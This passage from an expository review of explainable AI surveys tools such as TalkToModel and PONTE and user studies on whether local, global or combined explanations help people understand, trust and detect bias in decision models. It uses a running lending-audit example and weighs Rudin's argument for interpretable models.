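First, a language model translates the question into a query in a small formal language, similar to a database query language. The query can filter the data, change a feature, make predictions, calculate feature importance or find counterfactuals, and it can combine several of these. The software restricts the language model to queries that are valid for the dataset, so every query will run, although it may not be the one the user meant. Slack and colleagues compared the translations with correct queries they had written. The best model matched 64%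 of them exactly on German Credit, 66% on COMPAS and 77% on a diabetes dataset. For queries that combined operations in ways not found in the training examples, the figures were 45%, 24% and 51%. Current language models would probably do much better.

Second, the software runs the query. For feature importance, it computes explanations with KernelSHAP and four versions of LIME and picks the most faithful one, unless the user asks for a particular method. To measure faithfulness, it makes small random changes to the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the prediction changes. A larger change in the prediction gives the explanation a better score.

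This check favours one kind of explanation. With three features, it tests only the top-ranked one. For B1, it would select a ranking by slope, which puts income first, over her SHAP values, which put years at address first, although the two answer different questions. The software also runs the check separately for each case, so two applicants could receive explanations from different methods.

Third, the software writes the result as a sentence by filling in a template. The sentence names the group it describes, such as "data with age greater than 30". Slack and colleagues chose templates so that the answer could not include invented information.

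TalkToModel also carries filters from one question to the next. In an example with the diabetes data, a user asks what the model predicts for patients over 30 and what it would predict if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The share with predicted diabetes rises from 53% to 70%. The user then asks how important BMI is for the "over thirty group" and which two features matter more "for these people". The query language has an operation that looks up the previous filter to interpret such references. In the lending example, the regulator could ask about the rejected applicants with an income of 3, and then ask what would happen if "they" had six years at their address, without naming B1 and B4 again.

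Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard in a study of 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with training in machine learning. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five with each tool.

| | TalkToModel | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 86% | 75% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 92% | 66% |
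| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 94% | 74% |
| Machine-learning group: answers correct | 100% | 63% |
| Median time per question | 76 seconds | 159 seconds |

Of the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group. One person in the machine-learning group preferred looking at the data to getting an answer within seconds.

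Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for a single prediction. To answer them, participants had to find the right tab, switch to the local explanation of the right case, and then rank the features. Slack and colleagues blame those steps, which would mean that participants made many of their mistakes while moving from the whole model to one case.

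*Maxplain* (Deb, 2023), a later master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, complicates this account. It compared the same two tools on credit risk and on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, with 53 online participants for each tool. Participants saw screenshots instead of the live tools. Deb had chosen screenshots that contained the answer, so nobody had to search for the right tab. TalkToModel still did better overall (p = 0.0005), but not on every question.

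| Question about one person | TalkToModel: correct | Dashboard: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Credit: the three most important features | 93% | 46% |
| Credit: the effect of changing a feature | 63% | 81% |
| Credit: how likely the prediction is to be right | 56% | 65% |
| Reoffending: the two most important features | 100% | 78% |
| Reoffending: how likely the prediction is to be right | 85% | 59% |

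Navigation can't explain these differences. Participants repeatedly had trouble with the dashboard's contribution plots, which show SHAP values as bars that build up to the prediction. TalkToModel gives a ranked list in words, which is probably easier to read. The two experts who checked the questions answered them all correctly with either tool. Some questions were also flawed. One was about how likely the model was to be right, but the screenshot showed how often it was wrong.

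Participants in both studies answered questions that had one correct answer, which the tool could display. The results show that people find facts about a model faster and more reliably by asking in words, but not that they ask the right questions. A regulator who never asks about years at address will get no answer about it from either tool.

### Language models that choose and write explanations

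Newer systems also use language models to suggest what to look at next and to write the explanation. In the system from Zheng and colleagues, which they also call Intelligent Drill-Down, a language model reads the user's request and earlier steps, draws a chart of the data, and recommends three ways to divide the data further. It favours divisions that yield more information and fit what the user seems to want.

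The second criterion matters a great deal in an audit. Dividing the eight applicants by income reduces the uncertainty about the lender's decisions by 0.5 bits, while dividing them by group reduces it by only 0.19 bits. A system that ranked divisions only by information would suggest income first and might never show the difference between the groups. The regulator should therefore state the question explicitly instead of just following the suggestions.

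In *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026), conventional software calculates SHAP values and counterfactuals, and a language model only puts them into words. Vineis and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't work out the explanation itself because it has no access to another model's decision boundary. When it writes counterfactuals on its own, they often change too much or fail to reverse the decision.

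The process has five steps:

1. A profile describes the reader on four scales from 0 to 1, for technical language, length, depth, and emphasis on what to do next. A loan applicant and a bank officer start with different profiles.
2. The language model writes a text from the prediction, the SHAP values and the counterfactual, and puts a tag on every number.
3. A program reads the tagged numbers and compares them with the calculated ones, allowing a difference of 0.05. It also checks that the text mentions every feature that the counterfactual changes.
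4. A second use of a language model scores the style against the profile.
5. If any check fails, the writer receives a description of the problem and tries again, up to ten times.

The reader can then ask for changes, such as less jargon, and the system adjusts the profile. An optional component searches medical or financial literature to support statements that go beyond the calculated numbers.

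Vineis and colleagues tested PONTE on diabetes and loan-default data with two language models, with 100 texts for each combination. They compared it with the same language models writing one draft without checks.

| Share of texts that pass | One draft, no checks | PONTE |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers match the calculation | 96–99% | 100% |
| Every changed feature is mentioned | 80–95% | 97–99% |
| Style fits the reader | 39–97% | 94–99% |

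Without checks, 1% to 4% of the texts contained a wrong number and 5% to 20% left out part of the counterfactual. With checks, the texts that passed took fewer than two rounds on average, but 1% to 5% of texts never passed. For those, a lender sending rejection letters would need an alternative, such as a text from a template.

In a survey, 17 people played patients, doctors, loan applicants or bank officers and rated the texts. Most found them clear and satisfactory, and their judgements of the style largely matched the intended profiles. The four with a background in economics or finance were less positive than the nine computer scientists, particularly about whether the texts helped them see what to change. The survey did not test whether participants understood the model correctly.

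The perfect score for numbers doesn't rule out wrong explanations. If the allowed difference of 0.05 is absolute, a SHAP value of 0.03 could be reported as −0.02 and pass, which would reverse the direction of the feature's effect. The check also covers only the tagged numbers and the list of features, not the language model's reasons for them. A letter could correctly state that B1's short stay lowered her score by 5 points and then add that people who move often are unreliable borrowers, which nothing in the model supports. Vineis and colleagues rely on the literature search to prevent such additions, but they tested it only indirectly, by asking participants whether the texts were clear and logical.

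A text can also mislead when every number in it is right, because PONTE assumes that the explanations it receives are suitable. A letter based only on B1's SHAP values would match the calculation exactly but wouldn't tell her that a higher income could get her the loan.

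## What people gain over a single kind of explanation

Few experiments have tested whether people do better with several kinds of explanation than with one. The TalkToModel studies instead compared two ways of presenting much the same explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) counts 69 studies that used local explanations, four that used only global ones, and nine that used both.

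The experiments also measure different things. In some, people judge whether a prediction is right, in others they guess what the model will predict, and in others they try to notice unfairness. A person can get better at one of these tasks without getting better at the others.

### Adding explanations one screen at a time

Baniecki and colleagues tested the idea behind their grammar of explanations on a random forest that predicted which patients hospitalized with COVID-19 would develop acute kidney injury. Participants judged whether the model's prediction was correct for each of 12 patients, chosen so that the model was wrong about six.

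Participants saw three screens for each patient and answered after each one:

1. A *break-down* chart. Like SHAP, it divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the features, but it reveals the features in a single order instead of averaging over all orders.
2. The same chart, plus the patient's individual curve for the feature with the largest contribution.
3. All of the above, plus the patient's SHAP values and an individual curve for another feature.

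| | Screen 1 | Screen 2 | Screen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 52.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| Answers of "definitely yes" or "definitely no" | 23.1% | 29.4% | 35.3% |

The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 12.8% on the first screen to 5.2% on the last. Those answers counted as incorrect, so accuracy rose partly because fewer people abstained. Among people who gave an answer, the share who were right also rose, from about 60% to 69%.

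Most of the gain came with the second screen. The third added only 2.2 points, perhaps because SHAP values repeat much of what a break-down chart shows. The third screen sometimes lowered the share of correct answers. For one patient, that share rose from 10% to 53% with the second screen, then fell to 33% with the third.

The study had no control group. Everyone saw the screens in the same order, so the effect of the extra explanations is mixed up with the effect of a second and third look at the same patient. A group that saw only the first chart, but had as long to think, might also have improved. The choice of patients probably contributed to the improvement too. Three experts had examined 24 patients using all the explanations, and the team kept the 12 on which the experts agreed most. For those patients, the full set of explanations is likely to be fairly clear.

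The study also doesn't isolate the gain from moving between global and local explanations, because it added only local ones. The global explanations, permutation importance and partial dependence plots for the two most important features, were available throughout. The experiment therefore measures what people gain from more local explanations when they already have global ones.

The only direct evidence about combining the levels is a question that participants answered after each patient, about what had influenced their decision most:

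| Greatest influence | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| SHAP values or the second individual curve | 35.3% |
| The first individual curve | 27.5% |
| Comparing the local explanations with the global ones | 19.2% |
| The break-down chart | 16.7% |

In about one case in five, people thought the comparison between levels had mattered most. This impression doesn't show that they were right more often in those cases.

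The invitations went to data-science practitioners, but 17 of the 31 people who finished the questionnaire were third-year undergraduates. The findings therefore apply more to people learning to build models than to regulators or loan officers.

### Adding local explanations to global ones

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) did use separate groups. The model classified photographs, and the explanations used concepts people recognise, such as "striped" or "horse shape", instead of individual pixels. For one photograph, a concept's score estimates how much the concept changed the model's probability of "zebra", compared with a neutral baseline such as a blank image. Averaging the scores over many photographs gives the global explanation, just as global SHAP importance averages SHAP values, except that this average keeps the plus and minus signs.

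The participants were 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners. They guessed whether the model would call each of 40 photographs a zebra.

| Group | People | Correct guesses | Agreement between participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 27 | 69% | 0.35 |
| Global only | 28 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Global and local | 23 | 82% | 0.60 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

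Global explanations alone did not help, and they may have done slight harm (p = 0.03 before correcting for multiple comparisons). Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task was about single photographs, many of them odd, so global explanations had little chance to be useful. Some participants in the third group said they used both kinds together, giving a concept's local score more weight if the concept mattered more to the model in general.

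But the rise to 82% can't be credited to the combination, because no group saw only local explanations, and the local scores might account for all of it. The local scores also reveal part of the answer. For one photograph of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, all the concept scores were zero, and the model did not call it a zebra. Similarly, someone who has B1's SHAP values can add them to the average score of 37, get 33, and correctly predict a rejection without understanding how the model treats anyone else.

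The gain was also smallest on the 11 photographs that the model got wrong, where an auditor would most want it. On these, the group with both kinds of explanation guessed correctly 74% of the time, compared with 68% in each of the other groups, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Neither experiment compared local explanations alone with local and global ones together, a comparison a lender would need before adding a global chart to a loan officer's screen. According to the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), relevant studies disagree. Global explanations helped people understand the model and kept them from trusting it too much in some studies, but only added to the workload in others.

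The survey suggests that the results differed because of the task. Global explanations helped when people could not easily check a prediction by looking at the case, as with a defendant's risk of reoffending, but not when they could judge the prediction by reading a text. Lending is the first kind of task, since nothing in B1's file directly shows whether she would repay. That is a reason to expect some benefit, but the survey cites only two studies of each kind of task.

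### Which explanation exposes which unfairness

In the reoffending experiment described earlier, Dodge and colleagues looked at unfairness both in the model as a whole and in individual predictions. Half of the 160 participants judged a model trained on the original records, in which being African-American raised the predicted risk. The other half judged a version trained on records adjusted to reduce this bias. The weight on race was 0.177 in the first version and −0.036 in the second. In both groups, two of the six defendants each participant saw were chosen because changing only their race had flipped the original model's prediction.

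People noticed both problems. Besides marking down the predictions that depended on race, they rated the biased version as less fair than the adjusted one (p = 0.03). The style of explanation mainly affected how they judged the predictions that depended on race:

| Comparison of styles | Which one widened the fairness gap between the two kinds of case | p |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that would flip the prediction (local) against weights of features (global) | local | 0.02 |
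| Changes that would flip the prediction (local) against past outcomes by category (global) | local | 0.07 |
| Similar past defendants (local) against weights of features (global) | local | 0.07 |

The figures don't show that global explanations were better at exposing bias in the whole model. Their clearest effect was that people who already trusted machine learning to help with decisions rated the predictions as fairer when they saw a global explanation. This could be a drawback for an auditor, because an overview that makes a model look orderly may also make it look fair.

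The explanations based on similar defendants received the lowest fairness ratings, though the differences from the two global styles were marginal (p = 0.06 and 0.08). For 16% of the defendants in the test data, this kind of explanation undercut the prediction it was supposed to justify, because fewer than half of the people with identical records had the predicted outcome. Some of the low ratings were therefore probably a reaction to a weak justification rather than to unequal treatment.

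Dodge and colleagues recommend using global explanations to evaluate the model and local ones to scrutinise single cases. This workflow is sensible, but they did not test it, because each participant saw only one style of explanation.

The experiment also tested only a model that takes race as an input. The most effective explanation style stated that the prediction would have been different for a person of another race. In the lending example, the same style would never mention B1's group, so someone relying on it would find nothing wrong.

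### Understanding, trust and bias

If people understand a biased model better, they should trust it less. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* with 818 people, most of whom had little or no experience of machine learning. The participants judged a loan recommendation model that was heavily biased against women. On test data, it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

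In the first part of the study, each person saw one of six kinds of local chart for the same seven scenarios. One scenario showed a man and a woman whose features were identical except for sex but who received different recommendations. The scores below are for four of the six charts.

| Chart | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP values as stacked bars | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
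| SHAP values along a single bar | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| Individual curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |

People trusted the model most when they saw individual curves, which they understood far less well than the other three kinds of explanation. Across all participants, understanding and trust had a correlation of −0.28. Perceived bias accounted for nearly all of that correlation. People who understood more noticed more bias, and people who noticed more bias trusted the model less.

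The loss of trust was deserved. When Kaufman and colleagues replaced the model with one that approved people at similar rates regardless of gender or age, perceived bias fell by 0.33 standard deviations and trust rose by 0.44. An evaluation that counts higher trust as success could therefore favour the least revealing chart. This is a problem for much of the evidence on explanations, including the finding that short texts increased trust among staff at a carmaker.

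The comparison is a little unfair to individual curves, because one of the questions on understanding asked which feature influenced the decision most. Attribution charts show this directly, while readers of individual curves have to infer it. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also left combinations of explanation types to future work, so the study doesn't show whether individual curves and SHAP values would do better together.

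A more recent study let people move between levels themselves. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, built a dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard starts with an overall fairness score for each group, and users can then open four fairness measures, detailed charts, and a diagram of how the candidates' attributes relate to one another. The researchers invented the candidates and planted biases in the data so they could check people's answers.

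The participants were 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. Each chose an attribute, such as age, and tried to name the group that fared worst on it. Of the 70, 42 were right and 14 were wrong. The other 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "women".

Success had little to do with understanding the dashboard. The median score on a test about the dashboard and its measures rose only from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% afterwards, and neither score predicted who would find the right group, though time spent on the task did. How well people thought they understood the dashboard correlated more strongly with their earlier familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test results (0.26).

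Participants also made little use of the deeper level. One task asked which other attributes might lie behind the bias they had found. The diagram was meant for this, but only ten people used it, and 16 named it the least helpful part of the dashboard. The regulator in the lending example takes the same step when moving from a gap between the groups to years at address. The study suggests that people can read a gap off a summary without being able to find what might lie behind it. But it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the deeper views helped anyone.

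### Showing a model's bias next to each case

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) put a global explanation beside each individual decision. It is a chart showing how biased an AI adviser is overall and how much each feature contributes to the bias. The 48 non-expert participants decided whether to grant parole to candidates based on real criminal records, which the researchers had matched so that reoffending was equally common in every group.

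Each person made decisions under three conditions: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with both the recommendations and the bias chart. The simulated AI's recommendations were right half the time, and a random-number generator produced the charts.

| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and bias charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
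| Gap in accuracy between racial groups, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy between the sexes, in points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Ease of use, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's decisions fairer, but the number of decisions each person made is a simpler explanation. They measured the absolute size of each person's gap, so random variation doesn't cancel out across people, and that variation is larger when a person makes fewer decisions.

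Someone with no bias who is right 60% of the time would still have an average accuracy gap between racial groups of about 27 points with four decisions for each group, 19 points with eight, and 14 points with 16. The gaps in the table are no larger than these and shrink at about the same rate. This suggests that the unequal numbers did matter, although the researchers' earlier simulation found no significant effect.

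The share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 63% with the charts. This rise is hard to attribute to the charts, which were random and contained no information about who would reoffend. A fairer test would give every condition the same number of decisions and use charts computed from a real model.

### The case for one kind of explanation

A lender could look at this evidence and decide to give everyone a single, well-chosen explanation. There are four good arguments for doing so.

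One drawback of showing more explanations is that they can overload people. When Baniecki and colleagues asked their participants about drawbacks, 15 of the 21 who answered (71%) said that the extra analysis risked overloading people, and seven said that it could distract them from the most important factors. In the study of the vacancy dashboard, 22 of the 70 participants said they felt overwhelmed. Parole decisions with the bias chart were no more accurate, and people found the system harder to use. Some of the experts in *The explanation dialogues* thought that a global SHAP chart was no help at all in understanding a decision, and one of them recommended using few methods.

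Another argument for a single format is that it makes cases comparable. If the lender always reports SHAP values with the same reference sample, the regulator can compare the rejections directly. Years at address has a value of −5 for B1, −5 for B2 and −7 for B4, so the same feature counted against all three applicants. If B1 received SHAP values and B4 a counterfactual about income, nobody could see this pattern from their letters. A loan officer who reads the same chart every day also learns what a normal one looks like.

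A single format also makes it harder for a lender to pick a convenient answer. A lender with five methods and several reference samples can try them all and send the explanation that looks best. For instance, it could compare B1 only with her own group, which would give her years at address a value of 0.

In their last experiment, Kaufman and colleagues made two displays for the same biased model. One showed only the essentials, and the other added accurate information, including individual curves that appeared when the reader pointed at a feature. People who saw the fuller display perceived less bias (by 0.27 standard deviations) and trusted the model more (by 0.20), although they understood it almost equally well.

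The most far-reaching argument is that a lender should not need post-hoc explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made it in a 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. If a lender explains a complex model with a simpler one that imitates it perfectly, it could use the simpler model instead. An imperfect imitation is wrong about some people, and nobody can tell from the explanation which ones.

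Rudin also argues that a model need not be complex to be accurate. On tabular data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her best-known example is a list of three short rules about age, sex and past offences, which predicts reoffending about as accurately as the commercial tool COMPAS. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

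Using an interpretable model would prevent conflicting explanations from arising. Even Baniecki and colleagues, who work on post-hoc methods, describe interpretable models as a precise solution, in contrast to explaining a black box afterwards.

### Replies to the case for one kind

The evidence of overload is weaker than the 71% figure suggests. The question asked specifically about problems. Nine of the 30 participants did not answer it, so half of the whole group mentioned overload. The group as a whole also became more accurate and more confident as they received more explanations. The gains suggest that a second explanation, chosen to answer the question the first one raised, is worth having, and that a third adds little.

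Showing explanations one after another may also reduce cognitive load. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 participants worked with a partial dependence plot, permutation importance and KernelSHAP. Half saw the three in sequence and half saw them together. The experiment assessed usability and satisfaction, not whether either group understood the model better, and with ten people in each group it could detect only large differences.

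Applicants' explanations are comparable only if the lender uses the same procedure for everyone, but that procedure can include more than one method. Every letter could contain SHAP values and a counterfactual, computed with the same settings. A single method lets a regulator compare applicants only on what it measures. B1 and B2 have the same SHAP value for years at address, but B1 needs another three and a half years at the same address to get the loan and B2 needs nine and a half. A regulator who compared only the SHAP values would think that their short stays had hurt their applications equally.

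A lender limited to one explanation can still choose a convenient one. In the first part of the study by Kaufman and colleagues, participants perceived the least bias when they saw only individual curves, so a lender that wanted to hide bias could choose that chart. Their last experiment is not clear evidence against adding explanations, because the display without the added curves also had its axes removed. Having someone else choose the explanation limits the lender. A regulator could specify the methods, output and reference sample in advance, and could run the model itself.

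Rudin's objection to imitations does not apply in the same way to every post-hoc method. A counterfactual or an individual curve comes from running the lender's actual model, so it accurately shows what the model does with that input. Exactly computed SHAP values also add up to the model's real output. People can still draw wrong conclusions from these accurate results, as B1's income showed.

An interpretable model also needs more than one level of explanation. The credit model by Chen, Lin and colleagues, which Rudin helped to build, has both global and local explanations. Dodge and colleagues used a logistic regression in their experiment, which is simple enough for people to read its weights, but the style of explanation still changed how fair people thought the model was. The lending formula in this example is about as interpretable as a model can be, but the regulator could read all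 of it and still not know about the gap in approvals, because the gap depends on who applies.

Rudin's argument seems right for a bank that is about to build a new lending model. Lending data are mostly tabular, so the bank should have to show that a complex model is clearly more accurate before using one. But a regulator usually examines a model that the lender has already used to make decisions. Replacing that model would not show rejected applicants whether it had treated them fairly.
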